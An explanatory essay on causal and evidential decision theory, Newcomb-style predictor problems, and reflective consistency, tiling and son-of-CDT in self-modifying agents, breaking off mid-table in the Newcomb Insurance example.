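# Reflectively consistent decision theories: what they are, which puzzle cases they resolve, and which stay open

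## What are causal and evidential decision theory, and where do they disagree?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A decision theory is a rule that picks a choice based on the agent's beliefs and desires. Philosophers have argued for half a century over two such rules, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). The two give the same answer for most everyday choices, but they can disagree when something the agent cares about is correlated with its choice but not caused by it. The standard way to construct such a case is to include a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice, usually correctly, and acts on the forecast.

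An agent that expects to meet a predictor may also conclude that it would do better under a different decision theory. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would not choose to replace it. Both CDT and EDT fail this test in problems with predictors, for reasons that depend on how an agent works out the value of an act under each theory.

### Expected utility, beliefs and plans

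Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. Under both CDT and EDT, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She gives herself a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

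The probabilities in such a sum are the agent's own degrees of belief, and they change as she learns things. If she wakes up thinking there is a 30 percent chance of rain, that is her prior belief. When she sees dark clouds, she raises the figure to 70 percent, her updated belief. The usual rule for updating is conditional probability. The probability of rain given clouds, written P(rain | clouds), is the probability of both together divided by the probability of clouds. If 40 percent of mornings have dark clouds and 28 percent have both dark clouds and rain, P(rain | clouds) is 0.28 / 0.40, or 70 percent.

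A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is dark, leave it if the sky is clear". A precommitment is a step that binds the agent to a later choice. A guest who hands his car keys to the host before the first drink has precommitted to not driving home.

### Two readings of "if I do this"

Calculating an act's expected utility requires the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act, and "if" can be read in more than one way. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. That is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out, it has no influence on the next toss. An act can likewise be evidence for an outcome without helping to cause it. EDT counts such evidence in the act's favour, but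 CDT does not.

In EDT the agent conditions on the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is its probability given the act a. The result is how good you would expect the world to be if you learned that you had done a and updated all your beliefs on that news. The theory goes back to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. His later chapter *Decision* again treats preference as conditional expected utility.

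CDT changes one term:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Applying do(a) means setting the act to a by outside intervention, cutting every arrow that leads into the act, and recalculating the probabilities of only what lies downstream. A barometer shows how this differs from ordinary conditioning. Low air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of a storm.

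Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write both theories in roughly this way, but they add the agent's observations to the formulas, so under either theory she starts from beliefs already updated on what she has seen. They also note that the evidential formula is undefined for any act the agent is certain she will not perform, because conditioning on that act would mean dividing by zero.

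Robert Stalnaker proposed CDT in a May 1972 letter to his fellow philosopher David Lewis, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980). He used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would happen" where EDT uses the probability of S given A. If an act makes a good outcome more probable only by being a sign of it, Stalnaker wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for the act. Other causal decision theorists use different formulas, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these give the same recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions.

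The two theories agree in the student's case. If studying and passing are correlated only because studying helps, then P(pass | study) equals P(pass | do(study)), so both theories give the same expected utilities.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case where the two theories disagree in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both. The contents can no longer change. The agent knows all of this and wants as much money as she can get,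 so a dollar can stand for a unit of utility.

| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential agent treats her own choice as news about the forecast. If she one-boxes, there is a 99 percent chance that the predictor saw it coming and filled the box. If she two-boxes, there is a 99 percent chance that the box is empty. Her sums, which Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) sets out for a general audience, are:

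One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

She takes one box.

A causal agent asks what her choice will bring about. It will not bring about anything inside the closed box, because no arrow in the causal graph runs from her choice to the forecast. Call the probability that the box is full p. Since do(one-box) and do(two-box) both leave p where it was, she gets:

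One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whether p is 0.01 or 0.99, so she takes both boxes. If she knows how she reasons, she also knows that the predictor could work it out, so she expects the closed box to be empty. Stalnaker accepted this and thought that, after making the only rational choice, she should bet that she has not won the million. He did not think she should wish she had chosen otherwise, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds on that bet but not the contents of the box.

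The two agents can therefore choose differently even when they agree on how good the predictor is, on the direction of every causal arrow and on the value of money.

### The dominance argument

The most familiar argument for two-boxing needs no probabilities. One act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every possible state of the world, and it seems plain that nobody should choose a dominated act. In the table above, two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both columns. The closed box is already in one of those two states, so the agent should take both boxes.

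The same style of argument can go badly wrong. Our student might reason that if she is going to pass, she would rather have had fun (5 against 1), and if she is going to fail, she would still rather have had fun (−2 against −8), so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed while she compares the acts, when studying changes which of them is likely. Dominance reasoning works only if the states are independent of the acts, but causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which kind of independence it needs. Whether the closed box is full is *causally* independent of the agent's choice but not *probabilistically* independent of it, since the choice is strong evidence about whether the box is full. Causal decision theorists require only causal independence, so they accept the dominance argument about the boxes. Evidential decision theorists require probabilistic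 independence, so they think the argument repeats the student's mistake. As Schwarz observes in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, each side accuses the other of a mistake like hers.

We can also draw the table with the columns "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Paul Weirich holds in the Stanford Encyclopedia that this doesn't rescue one-boxing, because if dominance applies to any accurate table of the problem, it settles the problem. But this assumes that the first table has the right sort of columns for a dominance argument, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point more generally. Each method of imagining what would happen under another act has its own notion of dominance, so an appeal to dominance cannot decide between the methods. That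 seems right, and it makes the dominance argument more a clear statement of the causal view than an independent reason for it.

Two-boxers have a version of their argument that is harder to dismiss. In it, a friend who wants the agent to do well can see into the closed box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the closed box is empty or full, and the agent knows this without hearing the advice. An evidential agent who one-boxes therefore acts against the advice she knows a better-informed friend would give her. One-boxers reply that people who choose their way nearly always leave with the million, and two-boxers deny that this shows anything about who chose well. Schwarz reports that no consensus is in sight after more than fifty years.

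### The smoking lesion

CDT seems to leave agents poorer in Newcomb's problem, but EDT looks superstitious in a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this example, smoking does not cause lung cancer. A lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and, 99 percent of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 percent of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

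The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper saw that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, the lesion to a disposition to take both, and cancer to the empty box. An evidential agent who treats smoking as a strong sign of the lesion calculates the same expected values as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. A causal agent calculates that smoking is $1,000 better whether or not she has the lesion, so she smokes. This time the causal agent seems right, because the evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure just to avoid the bad news that she probably has the lesion.

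It is unclear how much this counts against EDT. The philosopher Ellery Eells responded with an argument now called the tickle defence. The lesion is supposed to work by making people want to smoke, and an agent can notice this desire (the "tickle"). Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT, like CDT, favours smoking. But the same reasoning leads an evidential agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem, so the defence gives up EDT's best-known verdict, one-boxing. Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own desires, and that decision theory should guide their choices too.

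Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, but they call the smoking lesion problem badly confused. In a population of evidential agents, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They advise philosophers to drop the case, and they base their own argument against EDT on other cases. The problem still poses a difficulty for anyone who thinks it is sensible both to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke. Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent can consistently do both, and Yudkowsky and Soares built functional decision theory to escape that conclusion.

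### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose the two are exact psychological twins who know they reason the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

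A causal agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever her twin does. An evidential agent cooperates because her twin will almost certainly choose as she does, so she would almost certainly get $1,000,000 by cooperating and only $1,000 by defecting.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma matches Newcomb's problem in every way that matters. In his version, which uses the same sums of money, a prisoner defects by taking a thousand dollars. She also receives a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand, and nothing she does now can affect whether she gets it. Newcomb's agent is in the same position, except that her million depends on a prediction that she will leave her thousand. Lewis argues that this prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice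 cannot influence it, and that nobody needs to think of it as a prediction. One excellent way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch. A fellow prisoner who thinks as she does is such a replica, so the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

The theories can disagree even if the twin is not an exact copy. Let q be the chance that the other prisoner chooses as the agent does. For an evidential agent, leaving the thousand is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking it is worth q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000. Leaving it is worth more when q is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Below that figure, both theories favour taking the thousand.

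CDT and EDT can disagree even without an uncannily accurate predictor. Schwarz gives a case with prison terms in which the agent is 80 percent confident that her partner will choose as she does. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. EDT favours silence because the agent can expect to serve an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if she confesses. CDT favours confessing because it shortens her sentence by three years if her partner confesses and by one year if her partner stays silent. Lewis sided with CDT and would have taken the thousand however alike the prisoners were. But he rejected the objection that Newcomb's problem is too far-fetched to teach anything, because he thought prisoner's dilemmas were "deplorably common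 in real life".

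## What does it mean for a decision theory to be reflectively consistent?

Suppose an agent who follows CDT learns on Monday that she will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday and the predictor will examine her on Tuesday. On Monday she can still change how she makes decisions. If she keeps CDT, the predictor will expect her to take both boxes, and she will probably leave with $1,000. If she becomes someone who takes one box, she will probably leave with $1,000,000. The change would come before the prediction and help cause it, so by her own causal reasoning she should stop following CDT, at least on Wednesday.

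Yudkowsky (2010) named this predicament in *Timeless Decision Theory*, before he wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Soares. A decision algorithm is reflectively inconsistent "whenever an agent using that algorithm wishes she possessed ...". She doesn't need the power to rewrite herself. A human two-boxer who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets being a two-boxer is reflectively inconsistent too. But the agent has to wish for a different way of deciding, not just for better luck. A smoker with the lesion may wish she had been born without it, but that wish doesn't count, because a different decision theory would not remove the lesion.

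We can make the definition more exact by replacing the wish with a choice. Suppose an agent that follows theory T is choosing its successor, meaning whatever will make its later decisions. The successor may be a new machine, a modified version of the agent, or the agent unchanged. Call a successor acceptable if T permits the agent to choose it. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a successor is acceptable if no other available one has a higher expected utility by the agent's present calculation.

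- T is reflectively consistent if at least one acceptable successor follows T.
- T is reflectively stable if there is an acceptable successor and every acceptable successor follows T.

### A satisficer is consistent but not stable

Every reflectively stable theory is reflectively consistent, but the reverse is not true. The standard counterexample, which Yudkowsky gives in *Reflective stability*, is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold instead of looking for the best one.

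Suppose a satisficer has a threshold of 100 and can build one of three successors. It expects another satisficer to achieve 120, a maximiser to achieve 300, and a machine that does nothing to achieve 0. Satisficing is reflectively consistent because the other satisficer exceeds the threshold, but it is not reflectively stable because the maximiser does too. The original satisficer has no preference between these two and will build whichever it considers first.

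This indifference matters more if the successors also build successors. If each satisficer has a 10 percent chance of building a maximiser, the chance that satisficing survives twenty generations is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. The change also goes only one way, because a maximiser with the same three options would pick 300 over 120.

### Dynamic consistency

Economists had a narrower notion, dynamic consistency, long before this one. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, she still prefers to carry out the plan she earlier judged best. Many people are not. For example, someone may prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365 days, but a year later prefer $500 at once to $505 tomorrow, even though the payments are the same and she has learned nothing new.

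She would also like her later self to decide differently, so she is reflectively inconsistent as well. Yudkowsky argues that every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent, but that an agent can be dynamically consistent and still want a new decision algorithm. His example is the Alphabetical Box. A mind-reading superintelligence offers a mother box A, with $1,000, and box B, with $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she chooses by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. Taking box A *because* this would save her daughter doesn't count, since she would still be weighing consequences. If she can rewrite herself, she should add an exception to her decision rule that makes her choose alphabetically when the boxes arrive. She is dynamically consistent because her preferences don't change between the planning and the choice, but reflectively inconsistent because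 she wants a different algorithm.

The causal agent in Newcomb's problem is a less clear case. On Monday the best plan is to take one box, and on Wednesday she would rather take both, so by the definition above she is dynamically inconsistent. Causal decision theorists can reply that she has not reversed any preference. She prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 on both days, and a resolution on Monday can influence the predictor, while a decision on Wednesday cannot. Yudkowsky answers that people who take one box get the same payoff whether they resolved to do so early or decided on the spot, so the timing should not matter. This disagreement is close to the original dispute about the boxes. But even if we accept the causal theorists' reply, the agent is still reflectively inconsistent, because on Monday she wants a different decision algorithm.

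### Ratifiability

Jeffrey, who founded EDT, later added a test for single acts. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility when we suppose that the agent has decided to perform it. The test relies on a gap between deciding and acting, in which the agent can compare her chosen act with the alternatives.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing passes. Once the agent has decided to take both boxes, she is 99 percent sure that the closed box is empty, so carrying out her decision is worth $11,000 and switching to one box is worth $10,000. One-boxing fails because, once she has decided to take only the closed box, she is 99 percent sure that it is full. Carrying out her decision is then worth $990,000, and switching to both boxes is worth $991,000.

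So the causal agent's act is ratifiable even though her theory is reflectively inconsistent. The opposite combination is also possible. Yudkowsky imagines an agent, Gloria, who works out what happens to people who make each kind of decision and then makes the decision with the best result. Gloria takes one box, which is not ratifiable, but she has no reason to want another rule because she already decides the way the causal agent wishes she herself did. Ratifiability concerns whether an agent would reverse a decision just after making it, not how her way of deciding affected the forecast.

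### Stable goals

An agent can also keep its goals while it changes its decision theory. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* uses the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees that he would then kill people, which he now objects to. For the same reason, a machine that wants only to make paperclips would refuse to adopt other goals.

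But suppose this machine follows CDT and expects to face a version of Newcomb's problem with a million paperclips in the closed box. It will want to change how it decides *because* it wants paperclips. Its goal is reflectively stable, but its decision theory isn't even reflectively consistent. This is why Yudkowsky calls agents reflectively stable "in some regard" rather than simply stable.

Conversely, an agent can keep its decision theory but change its goals if someone pays it to. A woman who cares far more about famine relief than about ice cream would take a pill that makes her prefer vanilla to chocolate, if taking it earned a large donation to famine relief.

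An agent may also want to keep its goals but fail to do so. According to Arbital, a less capable agent may not understand which changes to its own code would preserve its goals. It may then lose them by accident, even though it would have chosen a safe change if it had known of one.

### Which problems, and which changes?

Whether a theory is reflectively consistent depends on the problems the agent expects to face. The student in the earlier example expects an exam, and the examiner marks only the paper she hands in. If the outcomes of all her problems likewise depend on her only through acts she has already performed, she has no reason to give up CDT. Yudkowsky calls such problems action-determined and holds that no other kind of agent can do better on them than a causal one. CDT becomes reflectively inconsistent when the agent thinks it likely enough that she will meet a predictor. It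 also matters when she thinks of this, because if she first hears of Newcomb's problem with the boxes in front of her, changing theory would come too late to affect the forecast, and she sees nothing to gain from it.

Reflective stability also depends on the problems the agent expects to face. If a maximiser prefers apples to pears and expects to make only one more choice, between an apple and a pear, a device that grabs the nearest apple would serve it just as well as another maximiser, so both are acceptable successors. Maximising is stable only if the agent expects problems varied enough that no such device would do as well.

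No theory is reflectively consistent for every problem we can describe. The Alphabetical Box gives any expected utility maximiser a reason to change, and we could construct a similar problem for any other theory by having a superintelligence punish agents who follow it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be foolish not to change under such a threat, and he doesn't count the change against the original theory. Claims about reflective consistency therefore usually cover only fair problems, in which the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how it reaches its decision.

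Reflective consistency depends just as much on which changes the agent can make. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat an agent at two different times as two parties. The earlier agent trusts the later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify it. They add that any such claim is relative to a specific set of possible modifications. If the causal agent on Monday can change only her taste in music, she has nothing to gain and keeps CDT. If she has a switch that makes her take one box on Wednesday, she flips it. If she can rewrite all of her code, she may find a third rule that she prefers both to CDT and to CDT with the switch flipped.

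### From resolute choice to tiling

The idea of reflective consistency grew out of work on people who cannot rely on their own later choices. The economist Robert Strotz wrote about them in 1955, mostly about people who, as *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* puts it, overvalue consumption in the near future. His article distinguishes myopic choosers, who do whatever looks best at each moment, from sophisticated choosers, who predict their later preferences and plan around them, as Ulysses did when he had his crew bind him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Such precautions have drawbacks, though, and a person who could do without them would be better off.

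In that book, the philosopher Edward McClennen (1990) defended a third way, resolute choice: the agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because she adopted it. In the chapter *Connections*, he says he means it to address the dynamic inconsistency of agents who evaluate options in ways that conflict with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky shows how this inconsistency can lose an agent money, using a pair of preferences that many people have. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but they also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. Suppose a host will roll a hundred-sided die at noon and end the game if it shows more than 34. Before noon, such a person pays a penny to swap the $2,400 for the gamble on $2,500. If the game continues, she pays another penny to swap back. A resolute agent would stick to her plan to take the gamble, so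 she would not pay the second penny.

McClennen also described a game in which a player would like to bind herself even though her preferences never change. Row moves first and can trust Column or play safe. Column can then honour the trust or exploit Row. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column honours | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

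Whatever Row does, Column gets 1 more by exploiting than by honouring. Row foresees that she will exploit and plays safe, so each gets 2, when Row could have had 4 and Column 3. Column would give up 0.2 for a device that forced her to honour, since 2.8 is better than 2. If she is resolute, she can get the full 3 without the device, but only if Row can tell that she is resolute. If Row can't tell and plays safe, she still honours and gets 1, her worst result.

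In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked which disposition a self-interested agent would choose to have. A straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves her interests at each choice. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return. If people can read one another's dispositions well enough, constrained maximisers receive offers of cooperation that straightforward maximisers miss. Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser. If so, straightforward maximisation is reflectively inconsistent, although he did not use the term. His agent still uses one rule to choose her disposition and another to act, whereas a reflectively consistent agent would use the same rule for both.

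In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky made this demand explicit by extending dynamic consistency to the choice of a decision algorithm. He agreed with McClennen that it is better to be resolute than to spend resources binding oneself to a plan. But he thought it better still to have a decision rule that favours the planned act when the time comes, so that the agent doesn't need to be resolute. He admitted that he knew of no formal way to compare abstract decision algorithms by expected utility. One could prove an algorithm reflectively inconsistent only for a concrete problem, by working out what each alternative algorithm would do in it.

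Researchers later called this line of work "tiling". Yudkowsky compares an agent that builds successors very similar to itself to a tile that repeats across a plane. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in agents that act only on what they can prove. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, says that such agents tile when they approve building successors similar to themselves. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this difficult because it prevents an agent from proving in general that whatever its own proof system establishes is true. The agent therefore has trouble justifying its trust in a successor that relies on the same system.

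Demski and colleagues use a broader definition of tiling that also covers agents that reason with probabilities. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. An agent that is indifferent to a change has no motive to make it, so tiling in this sense is closer to reflective consistency than to reflective stability. They define tiling for a set of properties because one property rarely lasts without others. For example, an agent that takes one box because of its decision theory may stop doing so if it has reason to drop the theory.

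### What self-approval leaves open

An agent can be reflectively consistent and still have a terrible decision theory. Someone who always takes the option that comes first in the alphabet would choose "alphabetical" as his decision theory, since, as Yudkowsky remarks in a footnote, no decision theory comes before it. He is reflectively consistent, but he will do badly at almost everything else. A causal agent may be so proud of reasoning causally that no sum of money could persuade her to stop. She is also reflectively consistent, but only because she cares more about how she thinks than about what she gets. Yudkowsky calls this kind of consistency trivial.

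Agents with incompatible theories can also each approve of their own theory. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for any way agents can differ while each wants to stay as it is. Goals are the clearest case, since Gandhi and the paperclip machine would both refuse to swap goals. Prior beliefs are another, because an agent that updates by conditional probability will by default want its successors to start from its own prior. He thinks decision theories are a third. Updateless decision theory and son-of-CDT, the rule a causal agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself, both seem to be reflectively consistent, in different ways.

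Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that improves itself. He would expect such an AI to notice and correct a misunderstanding of general relativity as it became more capable, but not a bad decision theory that it approved of. It would judge the theory by the theory's own standard and find nothing to correct.

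## Why would a causal or evidential agent want to stop being one?

A causal agent that can rewrite itself before a predictor examines it will give up CDT. It will still two-box when the prediction was made before the rewrite, because it believes a rewrite can help only with later predictions.

### Two scans and one rewrite

Suppose a machine that follows CDT can rewrite its own code at noon. In the afternoon it will play Newcomb's problem once against each of two predictors, who are both right 99 percent of the time. The first predictor scanned the machine at 11:00 and has already filled the closed box or left it empty. The second will scan it at 13:00. Both forecast what the machine will do that afternoon, so the first has to work out from the old code how the machine will rewrite itself.

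At noon the machine calculates what each possible rewrite would cause. No rewrite can change what is in the first predictor's box, so the machine writes a successor that takes both boxes in the first game and collects the extra $1,000.

The second predictor will read the new code, so the rewrite helps cause its prediction. The machine therefore writes a successor that one-boxes in the second game, which raises its expected winnings there from $11,000 to $990,000.

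An outside observer who knows how good the predictors are would expect these average winnings:

| | First game (scan at 11:00) | Second game (scan at 13:00) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine keeps CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Machine writes the successor it prefers | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Machine one-boxes in both games | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The machine agrees with the observer about the second game but not about the first, where it expects one-boxing to lose $1,000. If the only alternative to CDT were a successor that one-boxes in both games, the machine would accept it, because the $979,000 gain in the second game outweighs the $1,000 loss in the first. The first predictor would probably have foreseen this and filled the box, so the machine would, oddly, end up richer with fewer rewrites to choose from.

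Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make the same argument in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1, somebody copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, any change the agent makes will be copied into both players, so it rewrites itself to cooperate. If it misses that chance, each copy at time 3 believes it can't influence the other's code, and both defect. The agent wants the same thing at both times, but at time 3 its choice can affect only one player's code.

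### Why son-of-CDT keeps itself

Son-of-CDT permanently follows the plan that looked best by a causal calculation made at the moment of the rewrite. In the example, the rewrite happens at noon, and the successor still relies on the noon calculation however late in the day it has to choose.

Suppose son-of-CDT gets its own chance to rewrite itself at 14:00. Both scans are over by then, so a fresh causal agent would see nothing to gain from one-boxing in either game. But son-of-CDT still evaluates its options as of noon, when the 13:00 scan had not yet happened and its result depended on what the machine would do later, including any rewrite at 14:00. By that calculation, switching to two-boxing in the second game would reduce the expected payoff from $990,000 to $11,000, and switching to one-boxing in the first would cost $1,000. Son-of-CDT would make neither change, so it is reflectively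 consistent.

This works only if the rule specifies a fixed starting time. A successor that updated the starting time whenever it rewrote itself would use 14:00 and would two-box in the second game. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, all later agents therefore keep the original starting time, when the causal agent first wrote code.

### Why the date looks arbitrary

Arbital calls this a moment of "magical significance". The two predictors in the example use the same method, are equally accurate and offer the same money. If the machine could have rewritten itself at 10:30, it would have chosen to one-box in both games.

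A causal theorist can answer that the games differ because the rewrite at noon could influence one forecast and not the other. That is a good reason for the machine to treat the games differently *at noon*. It is harder to see why its successor should still do so at 15:00, when it can influence neither forecast. At that point CDT would two-box in both games, and someone who thinks a good forecast is reason enough to one-box would one-box in both. Only son-of-CDT treats them differently, and it does so because of when its predecessor happened to get access to the code.

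Soares and Fallenstein have a more practical objection. Anyone who has the agent's original code can set up a problem that began before the rewrite. In their example, a researcher with that code can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent may rewrite itself before the researcher decides, but it sees no point in making itself refuse, because the researcher's forecast is based on the old code. It calculates that refusing would only make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If it is certain the researcher will predict that it won't rewrite itself, it would even pay $49 million to stop somebody from making it refuse.

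Some causal theorists are not troubled by a theory that recommends its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares report that two of them, Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the forecasts from both scans, so it one-boxes in both games and doesn't need to rewrite itself. EDT has problems when the agent learns what a forecast is before it has to act.

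The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known case. A woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, but the driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy and will leave her behind if she seems to be lying. The hitchhiker cares only about her own interests, and being left to die is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

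If she is the type who pays, the driver takes her 99 percent of the time and misreads her 1 percent of the time. If she is the type who refuses, those chances are reversed. Her average losses are:

Paying type: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refusing type: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Now suppose she has reached the city. A causal agent refuses to pay because paying would cost $1,000 and cannot affect whether she was rescued. An evidential agent also refuses. She already knows she is in the city, so refusing is no longer evidence that the driver left her behind. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains that if she sees herself refuse, she will conclude that the driver misread her. Both agents can foresee in the desert that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will usually leave them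 there.

Both would therefore like to bind themselves to pay. Before the driver reads her, either agent would spend up to $979,010, the difference between the two losses, on a device that made her pay on arrival. In the desert, an evidential agent has the same motive to change her decision theory as a causal agent has before a scan.

Causal and evidential agents differ about when it is too late to bind themselves. Suppose the driver has studied the hitchhiker's face and made her decision but not yet announced it. A causal agent no longer sees any use in binding itself, because that can't change the driver's mind. An evidential agent still does, because binding itself would be good news about what the driver saw. Once the driver opens the car door, neither agent wants to bind itself.

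*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes this difference generally: a causal agent changes her recommendation when she loses causal control over the outcome, and an evidential agent changes hers when she loses evidential control. The paper counts the hitchhiker and XOR blackmail among the cases that reveal EDT's dynamic inconsistency. XOR blackmail is a scheme that extracts money from evidential agents by sending them a carefully worded message.

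By one standard, EDT's inconsistency is worse. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that new evidence alone should not shift an agent's preferences in a direction she can foresee. He argues that her later self will have the same goals and more information, so she should trust that self's judgement as she would a better-informed friend's. He tests both theories on a Newcomb problem in which the open box holds $1, the closed box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time.

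Mary, an evidential agent, types her choice into a computer. She will see what is in the boxes before anyone reads her entry. Before looking, she values taking only the closed box at $9 and taking both at $2. After looking, taking both will seem $1 better, whether the closed box is empty or full. She knows this in advance, so she fails the test. A causal agent passes because she prefers taking both boxes before and after looking.

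If Mary could change her entry after looking, and the predictor forecast her final entry, she would expect to switch to both boxes and average only $2, so she would pay up to $7 for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an evidential agent can expect to be worse off for learning something true. But a causal agent passes Arntzenius's test and still wants to bind herself in the desert, so passing the test is also not enough for reflective consistency.

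### A worse plan, step by step

Causal theorists' standard defence of the agent who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 is that the predictor gave her a worse set of options and she made the best of them. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed presents a case he devised, Newcomb Insurance, in which the causal agent makes choices that she knows are, taken together, worse than an alternative. Schwarz analyses the case in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*.

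The open box is now empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. She is almost certain that the forecast is right. After she chooses, but before she sees what is in the box, she must bet on the forecast. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
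|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

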